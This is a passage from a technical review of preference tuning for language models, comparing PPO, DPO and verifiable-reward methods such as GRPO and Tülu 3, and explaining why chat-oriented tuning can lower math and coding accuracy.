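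PPO can use such unjudged prompts, which is an advantage over DPO. But the training and test questions in GSM8K are of the same kind, so part of the score of 62 comes from practice on similar questions. When the researchers mixed math and coding requests into the general prompts, the GSM8K score changed by no more than 1.5 points in either direction, and the coding score changed by between −3.0 and +1.1 points.

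### Training for too long

Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model for three passes through the prompts instead of one. The GSM8K score peaked at the end of the first pass and then fell, while the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, so the chat score alone would not have shown that math was getting worse. In some experiments, training beyond one pass made the model collapse.

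Weakening the penalty on drift, which is set by $\beta$, produced a similar conflict. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest $\beta$ tested, but GSM8K scores dropped. GPT-4 rated the training answers and also judges AlpacaEval, so optimizing harder for the reward raises that score. Ivison and colleagues interpret the math loss as an alignment tax that developers can partly control by adjusting $\beta$.

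PPO also took much longer to train. A run with a 13B model and a 13B reward model took about three days on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model. DPO on the same data took nine hours. Generating new answers took more than 95 percent of PPO's training time. A faster version that generated more answers at once cut the time by a factor of five but lowered the overall average by 0.6 points, nearly as much as PPO's average lead over DPO.

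### A less clear result on Llama 3

PPO's coding advantage almost disappeared when Ivison and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B. The "Overall" score is the average of all six skill categories.

| Llama 3 8B version | Reasoning | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 | 65.8 |
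| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 40.6 | 48.2 | 58.9 |

Every preference-tuned version scored below the SFT model in coding, and only PPO with the 70B reward model and UltraFeedback prompts improved reasoning. Apart from the mixed-prompt run, coding scores fell by at most 1.4 points, which could be chance. But these results don't support the idea that PPO generally improves coding.

With the same reward model, switching from UltraFeedback prompts to mixed prompts lowered the reasoning score by 20.2 points. The same change lowered it by only 0.8 points on Llama 2 13B. Ivison and colleagues remark only that mixed prompts did not improve performance. A change in answer format or a training run that went wrong could explain a drop this large, but the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Instruction following fell by only 2.8 points, so a chat test might not have revealed the problem.

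The paper's text also contradicts its results on which algorithm did better. The text states that DPO outperformed PPO on Llama 3, as in the other experiments. But PPO had the higher overall average on all five datasets with Llama 2, and two of the three PPO versions beat DPO on Llama 3. The names were probably swapped by mistake.

### PPO with rewards from unit tests

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a much larger advantage for PPO in programming, but they used a different kind of reward. They trained Code Llama on APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests. Under PPO, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

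APPS has no preference pairs, so the study compared PPO with an iterative form of DPO. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and the tests separated correct from incorrect ones. If none was correct, a solution from the dataset served as the preferred answer. The table gives pass@5 in percent for the three difficulty levels.

| Code Llama version | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
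|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 7B, iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 7B, PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 13B, SFT | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 13B, iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 13B, PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 34B, SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 34B, iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| 34B, PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO lowered the score at every size and difficulty. PPO's benefit grew with model size, from no improvement at 7B to more than doubling the share of competition problems solved at 34B. This may be because a weak model rarely writes a program that passes every test, so its rewards rarely distinguish one attempt from another.

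The difference was even larger on CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems. The 34B model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, checked them on the public tests and submitted ten for hidden tests. It solved 15.2 percent of problems after SFT, 22.4 after PPO and 3.2 after iterative DPO. Ordinary DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs brought the score to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. This suggests that the training run failed, so the zero score does not show how much programming skill DPO usually removes.

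### The settings that made PPO work

PPO itself did badly before Xu and colleagues adjusted it. Their basic version, with a batch of 64, cut the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6 after SFT to 18.0. Iterative DPO scored almost twice as much. Three changes, added one after another, reversed the result:

- Advantage normalization raised the score to 38.1. The advantage measures how much better an answer did than PPO's value network expected, and normalization puts these numbers on a common scale within each batch.
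- A larger batch raised it to 42.3, since each update then averaged over more answers.
- A slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4. With a fixed reference, the penalty on drift can hold the model too close to its SFT version on hard problems.

Ivison and colleagues also normalized advantages, but got stable training on chat preferences with a batch size of 64 and a fixed reference model. The best settings therefore seem to depend on the task. Researchers who try PPO with only one group of settings could easily conclude that it is worse than DPO.

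Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for DPO's failures. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives probability 0.5 to each of the first two and zero to the third. The data contains a single pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the trained model's probabilities for these two answers, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

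DPO's loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever the rejected answer's probability, $b$, is zero and the preferred answer's probability, $a$, is positive. A model can therefore minimize the loss by giving the preferred answer with probability 0.1, the rejected answer with probability 0, and a third answer, which nobody judged, with probability 0.9. PPO's objective excludes this outcome because it penalizes any probability on an answer that the reference model would never give. The proof applies to exact minima, and real training stops before reaching them, so it shows that DPO can produce this outcome but not how often it does.

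### Why the two comparisons don't combine

The Tülu chat comparison and the APPS unit-test comparison differed in both the reward and the DPO data. In the Tülu experiments, PPO could earn reward for a wrong solution that a judge would rate highly. On APPS, the reward measured whether a program passed the available tests. The Tülu DPO runs used stored chat pairs, while the APPS runs used newly generated programs sorted by test results. Averaging the two sets of results would mix the effect of the algorithm with that of the reward.

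Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on chat preferences, using Llama 2 7B and the HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42 percent of cases, DPO's better in 30 percent, and the rest as ties. The comparison measured only the quality of chat answers, so it doesn't show which algorithm is better for math or code.

### Later evidence

More recent math studies offer only indirect evidence. *BPO* (2025) proposes a variant of DPO and tests it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math 7B with five competition-level benchmarks. Plain DPO averaged 41.0, compared with 44.4 for SFT and 46.7 for the new variant. But most of the gap between DPO and SFT comes from AIME 2024, where the DPO model solved two of the 30 problems and the SFT model solved six. The result suggests that DPO still needs care with newer math models, but it doesn't show that PPO would have done better.

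*MARGE* (2025) uses PPO and DPO as baselines for training on math, with DPO pairs made from correct and incorrect solutions. PPO was still sensitive to its settings in practice. Its runs failed to converge with the sampling settings that worked for the study's own method, so the researchers had to tune PPO's settings separately.

The Allen Institute for AI, where Ivison and several colleagues had run the matched comparison, used DPO for the preference stage of *Tulu 3*. It used reinforcement learning only in a final stage with verifiable rewards, and did not make PPO on chat preferences its standard recipe.

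## Why can preference tuning lower accuracy in math and code?

Preference tuning can lower accuracy in math and code in at least three ways. DPO can make correct solutions less likely even as its loss falls. A reward model can give high scores for style or length instead of correctness. Training on a narrow range of prompts can weaken skills that those prompts rarely require. Experiments have shown all three effects, but often on tasks other than math and code, so it is less certain how much each contributed to the drops in accuracy seen in open models.

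### When the correct solution becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the margin $h_w - h_l$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a correct solution a log-probability of −40 and an incorrect one −42, and training lowers these to −44 and −66. The correct solution has lost 4 and the incorrect one 24, so the margin is 20. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the correct solution is about 1/55 as likely as before.

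*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". It also occurs outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers on test data.

Because the margin is measured in log-probabilities, it is easy to widen by making the rejected answer less likely. Cutting that answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the margin as much as raising the preferred answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.8. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the loss can keep falling this way regardless of what happens to the preferred answer's probability.

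Math and code pairs also remove a natural stopping point. If judges choose the preferred answer with probability $p$, the average loss is lowest at a margin of

$$h_w - h_l = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best margin is about 14 if judges agree 80 percent of the time and about 46 if they agree 99 percent. But a correct solution always beats an incorrect one, so $p$ is 1 and the best margin is infinite. The margin is then no longer limited by $\beta$, and longer training can keep lowering the probability of the incorrect solution.

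Some decline in the probability of the preferred answers is normal. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that if these answers are typical of what the reference model writes, the average of $h_w$ equals minus a Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is never negative, so the average log-probability of the answers must fall whenever the model changes how likely it is to write them.

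DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, and the harm depends on which answers become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the words that gained most were other spellings of "Yes". When they trained it to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that gained included "No" and "Never". In math, the first result would be like switching to another correct solution, and the second would be like switching to a wrong one.

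Jian and colleagues tried something similar with the question of what 11 times 12 is. They paired five correct responses from a small Qwen model with five incorrect ones, but left out the model's most likely response, which was not a preferred one. DPO made the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted response more likely. DPO can therefore make a mistake more common if it is already the model's most likely answer and the training pairs don't include it.

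### Why similar solutions make this worse

Correct and incorrect solutions to a math problem often share most of their steps. Two solutions might both find that a baker has 27 rolls left, and differ only in whether they calculate 27 divided by 9 as 3 or 4. The shared opening steps cancel out of the margin, so the loss doesn't change if they become less likely.

Jian and colleagues derive when one DPO update lowers the preferred answer. To a first approximation, its log-probability changes in proportion to

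$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

Here $g_w$ is the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and $g_l$ is the same for the rejected answer. If the two answers are unrelated, the second term is near zero and the preferred answer becomes more likely. But if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.8, the result is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the update lowers the preferred answer's log-probability. The rejected answer's log-probability falls four times as fast, so the margin still grows.

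*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares gradients on three datasets. The gradients that make preferred answers more likely conflicted with those that make rejected answers less likely, and they did so much more on MATH solutions than on chat answers or film reviews. On MATH, incorrect solutions also had consistently larger gradients than correct ones. The researchers expect the same problem in programming, where correct and incorrect programs often share function headers and much of their logic.

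However, similar wording does not reliably predict displacement in chat data. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, sorted by different measures of similarity. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. A measure based on the model's internal representations did predict it, and training on pairs with low similarity on that measure made the preferred answers more likely.

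### Does displacement lower accuracy?

A model can become less likely to produce the reference solution and still reach the right answer another way. Oh and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each MATH training problem and ran DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. Although such pairs are especially prone to displacement, DPO raised Qwen3 4B's average score on seven math benchmarks from 38.8 to 47.9. The score of Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already post-trained, barely changed.

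In longer training with a simpler method, accuracy on 500 MATH problems dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps. The method is meant to raise the probability of correct solutions and lower that of incorrect ones, without pairing them, but the log-probabilities of both kept falling. Oh and colleagues note that the developers of Smaug, a family of open models, had reported a similar collapse with DPO.

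Another experiment supports the idea that the push against incorrect solutions causes the problem. Oh and colleagues estimated where training was heading and used the estimate to shrink harmful updates early. Accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 66.7 to 74.5 percent, and long training no longer caused a collapse. Halving the penalty on every incorrect solution did not help, so the timing and choice of updates mattered too.

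These results show that displacement can accompany a serious loss of math accuracy. It is unclear whether displacement caused the changes of a few points after DPO on chat preferences, because the studies that reported those changes did not track the probabilities of correct solutions. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often harmless in general chat training, since DPO has worked well there.

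### Adding a likelihood term

One remedy is to reward the preferred answer directly. Developers can add an SFT term to the DPO loss, which raises the loss whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely. The method DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced with Smaug in 2024, applies a penalty only when that answer falls below its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_w - h_l - \lambda\max(0,\,-h_w)\big]\Big)$$

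In the example with log-probabilities of −44 and −66, $h_w$ is −4. If $\lambda$ is 5, the penalty is 20 and cancels the whole margin, so the loss stays at 0.69. *Rethinking DPO* argues, however, that DPO-Positive shares DPO's basic weakness. If the log-probability of the incorrect solution falls by another 20, the loss returns to 0.13 even though the correct solution is no more likely than before.

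Oh and colleagues compared both remedies with plain DPO. "Average" covers the seven math benchmarks, and all scores are percentages.

| Method | Qwen3 4B: GSM8K | Qwen3 4B: average | Qwen2.5-Math 7B: average | Llama 3.2 3B: GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.5 | 38.8 | 43.6 | 77.5 | 29.6 |
| DPO | 85.1 | 47.9 | 45.6 | 78.3 | 29.7 |
| DPO with SFT term | 88.6 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 78.2 | 29.5 |
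| DPO-Positive | 82.3 | 44.9 | 47.2 | 72.0 | 25.0 |

Neither remedy was reliably better than plain DPO. The SFT term added 3.6 points on GSM8K for Qwen3 but lowered the model's average by 2.6, so the gain on easy problems came with losses on harder ones. DPO-Positive did best of the three on the math-specialized Qwen model, but on Llama it lowered the GSM8K score by more than five points and the score on the 500 MATH problems from 43.2 to 33.3. Oh and colleagues tested these methods as rivals to their own, though they report that their method also beat each rival at the best settings they found for it.

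Developers still use the SFT term with newer reasoning models. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) included it in *ChainPrune* when training a 7-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, rose from 31.3 to 35.0 percent, and the average length of its correct answers fell by almost a quarter. But they also chose the training pairs in a new way, so the SFT term may not have caused these improvements.

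Another option is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. Razin and colleagues tested this on refusals of unsafe requests. DPO had cut the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, even though they were training it to refuse. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop, and training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar answers raised the refusal rate further. This filtering discarded 95 percent of the data, and the experiment did not include math or code.

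### When the reward model favors the wrong qualities

A reward model trained on chat may give higher scores to long, organized answers whether or not they are correct, and PPO then makes such answers more common.

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, isolated the effect of length by using PPO with a reward equal to the number of words divided by 100. They scored the answers with a strong 34-billion-parameter reward model, and these scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell while the length reward kept rising. A shallow reward can therefore do harm in a longer run even if it looks useful early on.

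Kim and Seo got better results by using different rewards for open-ended questions and questions with a definite answer. For open-ended questions, they rewarded length, relevance and a lack of repetition. For questions with a definite answer, they replaced the length reward with similarity to a reference answer. The strong reward model's scores then rose throughout training, and the researchers report a smaller alignment tax on a broad collection of other language tasks. They did not measure the tax on dedicated math or coding benchmarks. The method needs a reference answer for each question with a definite answer and a way to sort the questions. Kim and Seo used GPT-4 to sort them.

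The most direct evidence on math and code comes from reward models that write explanations of their choices. Such a model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. It might prefer a correct solution for its neat numbered list and miss the arithmetic error in the other one. Choosing by formatting would reward the error whenever the tidier solution is wrong.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often reward models pick the better answer for faulty reasons, using Gemini 3 Pro to compare each explanation with a reference explanation. Two reward models picked the better answer almost equally often on the preference test HelpSteer3, 74.7 and 74.1 percent of the time. But 59 percent of the first model's correct verdicts rested on faulty reasons, compared with 40 percent for the second. A Qwen3 8B model's average score collapsed during RLHF with the first reward model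 but kept improving with the second.

The remedy was to train the reward model on its reasons as well as its verdicts. Lai and colleagues compared three reward models at each of two sizes: an ordinary Qwen3 model, one trained only to give correct verdicts, and one rewarded only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. They used each to train the same Qwen3 8B model on prompts from Chatbot Arena. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Arena-Hard v2 measures chat quality.

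| Judge used in RLHF | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 50.8 | 77.6 | 67.6 | 32.0 | 26.5 |
| 8B, ordinary | 48.8 | 77.7 | 64.8 | 35.0 | 46.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 47.4 | 73.7 | 58.3 | 30.3 | 53.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 51.5 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 26.9 | 59.5 |
| 14B, ordinary | 50.5 | 76.1 | 64.1 | 29.6 | 51.0 |
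| 14B, trained on verdicts | 50.1 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 31.6 | 55.9 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 49.4 | 76.5 | 67.2 | 31.6 | 60.2 |

All six RLHF models scored lower on AIME 2025 than the model they started from, and five scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Chat quality rose by at least 20 points in all six. Chat training therefore still conflicts with technical skill in a much stronger model than those of 2023, although most of the losses are small.

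Training the 8B judge on reasons as well as verdicts raised the final model's LiveCodeBench score from 47.4 to 51.5 and its AIME 2025 score from 58.3 to 64.2. Since the judge's training was the only difference, this is good experimental evidence that a better reward model can reduce the loss of accuracy. But with the 14B judge, the LiveCodeBench score fell slightly, from 50.1 to 49.4, so the evidence of a benefit in code comes from only one judge size. Differences in AIME 2025 scores are also uncertain because the test has only 30 problems.

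The better judge also had drawbacks. At 8B, the score for following precise instructions fell to 26.9, the lowest in the table. Training required a reference explanation for every pair, written by Gemini 3 Pro, and a second model, with about 120 billion parameters, to check the judge's reasons.

### When training erodes earlier skills

A model can also lose a skill because the new training doesn't include it. Preference tuning changes weights that many tasks share, so a change that improves chat answers can worsen translation or arithmetic.

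Measuring this loss in RLHF models goes back to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO on customers' prompts lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), and French-to-English translation. DROP includes some counting and arithmetic about a passage, but none of the four is a math or coding benchmark, and the researchers checked code only through selected examples. InstructGPT is strong evidence that RLHF can reduce skills a model already has, but not that it reduces math or coding skill.

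Their remedy was to keep practicing on pretraining text during PPO. They added a term to the usual RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

This term rewards the model for predicting passages $z$ from the pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding it reduced the drops in score on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above that of the GPT-3 base model, though reading comprehension and translation scores remained below the base model's. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before. The full training run for the largest model used less than 2 percent as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining.

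Groups that tuned Llama 2 could not copy this remedy exactly, because Meta had not released the pretraining data. They could strengthen the penalty on drift by raising $\beta$, but Ouyang and colleagues found that this worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model made little difference.

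A drift penalty can also have mixed effects within math. When Oh and colleagues added one to their simpler method of training on correct and incorrect solutions, accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 66.7 to 71.7 percent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.8 to 76.6 percent.

### Averaging the weights before and after tuning

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the tradeoff during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA 3B on conversations (SFT), then repeatedly trained it on its own highest-reward answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. They compared the tuned model with its SFT version, so these changes come from the preference step alone.

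They tried several ways to limit the loss, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only a small set of added parameters. All of these preserved more skill but gave up some reward. The best tradeoff in nearly every comparison came from averaging the weights of the model before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}$$

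If a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 after, averaging with an $\alpha$ of 0.2 gives 0.52. Averaging needs no further training, so developers can try many values of $\alpha$ with little compute. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2. They also developed a version with separate values for the early, middle and late layers, because averaging the early layers alone improved both the reward and the older skills.

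On Zephyr-Beta, this layered version modestly raised the reading comprehension score, from 37.5 to 38.9, and the translation score, from 36.6 to 37.2. Chat quality, measured by win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, also rose slightly, from 8.1 to 9.3 percent.

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF worked less well for Lin and colleagues than in InstructGPT. They used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, yet weight averaging beat this method on two of three benchmarks. They suggest that the sample of pretraining text was too small, at about 0.01 percent of the full pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues did not test averaging, so the two studies don't conflict. Lin and colleagues did not test math or code, so weight averaging is a plausible but undemonstrated remedy for losses there.

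### Which cause fits the losses in open models?

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPO on the StackExchange and Nectar pairs lowered coding scores but PPO on the same pairs did not, so poor preference judgments alone can't explain those losses. Either displacement or DPO's use of stored answers, instead of ones the model generates during training, could explain them.

GSM8K scores fell during overlong PPO while chat scores kept rising, which fits a flawed reward better than forgetting, though forgetting could produce the same pattern. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether the reward model scored the new wrong solutions higher than the correct ones the model had written before. If it did, the reward was at fault. Otherwise, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

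## What changed when training rewarded correct answers?

Judges and reward models can be wrong about which solution is better, but a program can check the final answer to a math problem whose answer is known. From 2024 on, open developers used such checks to sort solutions into preference pairs, and later as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Math scores rose much more than they had after training on most chat preferences. But some of the largest gains came from pairs that nobody had checked for correctness, and part of the improvement disappeared on unfamiliar tests.

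### Building pairs from checked answers

One GSM8K training problem says that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and asks for the total, which is 72. Suppose a model writes these four solutions:

- A: Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 72.
- B: Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 62.
- C: Twice 48 is 96, and 48 + 96 = 144.
- D: One and a half times 48 is 72.

A program compares each final number with 72, so A and D pass and B and C fail. Developers can then train the model to prefer A to B and D to C. The program doesn't check the steps, so a solution that reached 72 through two mistakes that canceled out would also pass.

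*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) applied this procedure to Llama 2 70B Chat. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems. The researchers added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones, so that every problem had at least one, and dropped problems that the model never got wrong. They made ten pairs for each remaining problem, 55,000 to 60,000 in total, and trained the model on them. The new model then wrote the solutions for the next round.

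The table gives test accuracy in percent. The "likelihood term" is the SFT term that developers can add to the DPO loss.

| Training of Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 |
| DPO on the pairs | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 |
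| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – |

GSM8K accuracy rose by 26 points, while DPO on chat preferences usually added only a few. The last round added only about seven correct answers out of 1,319 problems, so the gains had nearly stopped. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting, since an answer that the scoring program can't find counts as wrong. But SFT on correct solutions also teaches the format, and it scored 7.9 points below the first round.

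The MATH results are less impressive. In the first round, the full method beat simple imitation of correct solutions by only 0.9 points, and the later rounds added 3.1 more. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) lists GPT-3.5 at 80.8 percent on GSM8K and 34.1 percent on MATH. Llama 2 had therefore caught up with GPT-3.5 on the school problems in GSM8K but not on the competition problems in MATH.

New solutions helped more than extra pairs from the old model. A single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8 percent accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 78.0 percent after two rounds.

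### Why the likelihood term mattered

Plain DPO did badly even though its pairs were sorted by correctness. It lowered the SFT model's score by 4.9 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MATH. Reliable labels therefore don't prevent likelihood displacement. When Pang and colleagues trained on GSM8K, the log-probability of the correct solutions fell under plain DPO and rose once they added the likelihood term:

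$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the correct solution in tokens, and $\alpha$, set to 1, is the weight of the likelihood term. The DPO term raises the correct solution's log-probability with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(h_w-h_l))$, which shrinks as the margin between the two solutions grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this strength starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.012 at a margin of 20. For a solution of 100 tokens, the likelihood term has a constant strength of 0.01, so it is much weaker than the DPO term at first but nearly as strong once the margin reaches 20.

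SFT on correct solutions made both correct and incorrect solutions more likely, probably because they share so much of their text. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

The term is not always necessary. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, plain DPO raised the same model's accuracy from 77.8 to 82.8 percent, more than SFT did, and adding the term raised it by only two more points. A similar term had mixed effects on Qwen3 4B in Oh and colleagues' tests. Llama 2 70B Chat was much weaker at math than Qwen3 4B, which may be why it benefited more from training on correct solutions.

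Gains are also typically smaller when SFT has already taught the model a lot of math. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), iterative DPO after SFT raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model by 5.5 points on GSM8K, to 80.6, and by 5.6 points on MATH, to 46.7.

### Finding the first wrong step

Pairs of whole solutions give DPO no information about where a mistake occurred. In solution B above, the first step is correct and only the addition is wrong, but DPO treats all of B as the rejected answer. If B had continued with correct steps from 62, DPO would have made those steps less likely too.

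Step-DPO, a 2024 method, uses only the first mistake in a solution. According to *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Step-DPO keeps the correct steps before that mistake and trains the model to prefer a correct next step to the incorrect one. For Natalia's clips, the prompt would be the problem followed by "half of 48 is 24". The preferred continuation would be "48 + 24 = 72", and the rejected one would be "48 + 24 = 62".

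Checking the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong first, so Step-DPO needs another source of labels. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), it relies on stronger language models to judge the steps. Other methods estimate each step's value by searching through possible continuations. Full-Step-DPO trains a separate model to score every step, then uses all the scores instead of only the first error. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Step-DPO notably improved results on word problems.

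### From pairs to rewards

Reinforcement learning doesn't need preference pairs, because it can reward each solution the model writes based on whether it is correct. PPO can do this, but its value network is usually about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which instead compares each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves the memory a value network would use.

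GRPO repeats these steps:

1. The current model writes a group of $G$ answers to each question. DeepSeek used 64.
2. A reward model or a program scores every answer.
3. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. An update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

For answer $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

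$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and correctness earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The update then maximizes

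$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in answer $i$ under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a good answer stops increasing a token's probability once that probability has risen by 20 percent. The last term is the usual penalty on drift from a reference model.

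DeepSeek ran GRPO on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that already had extensive math pretraining and SFT. The GSM8K score rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent and the MATH score from 46.8 to 51.7, close to the 92.0 and 52.9 that *DeepSeekMath* lists for GPT-4. Accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese school-math test, rose from 84.6 to 88.8, so the gains extended beyond the two English benchmarks. But most of the model's MATH score came from earlier training, and reinforcement learning did not raise the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts.

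DeepSeek scored new solutions with a reward model and did not yet check their answers directly. It had trained that model on solutions labeled by whether their answers were correct. The rewards were therefore still based on correctness rather than on what a chat user would like, but a reward model can make mistakes that a program comparing two numbers would not.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

*Tulu 3* checked answers directly in the last stage of training. The model was trained with PPO and received a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with the standard penalty for drifting from the starting model. The prompts were the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, plus about 15,000 instructions that a program could verify, such as writing a required number of words. None of the prompts asked for code.

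The table shows scores in percent after each stage, with HumanEval at pass@10. Meta's own assistants have the same Llama 3.1 base models.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 12.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 84.3 | 42.0 | 83.9 | 33.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, verifiable rewards | 87.6 | 43.7 | 83.9 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.4 | 42.5 | 86.3 | 24.2 |
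| Tülu 3 70B, SFT | 91.1 | 53.7 | 92.9 | 26.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 93.5 | 62.3 | 92.4 | 49.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B, verifiable rewards | 93.5 | 63.0 | 92.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 93.7 | 56.4 | 93.6 | 33.4 |
| Tülu 3 405B, SFT | 93.6 | 63.4 | 95.7 | 30.4 |
| Tülu 3 405B, DPO | 94.2 | 59.9 | 97.2 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B, verifiable rewards | 95.5 | 67.3 | 95.9 | 51.4 |
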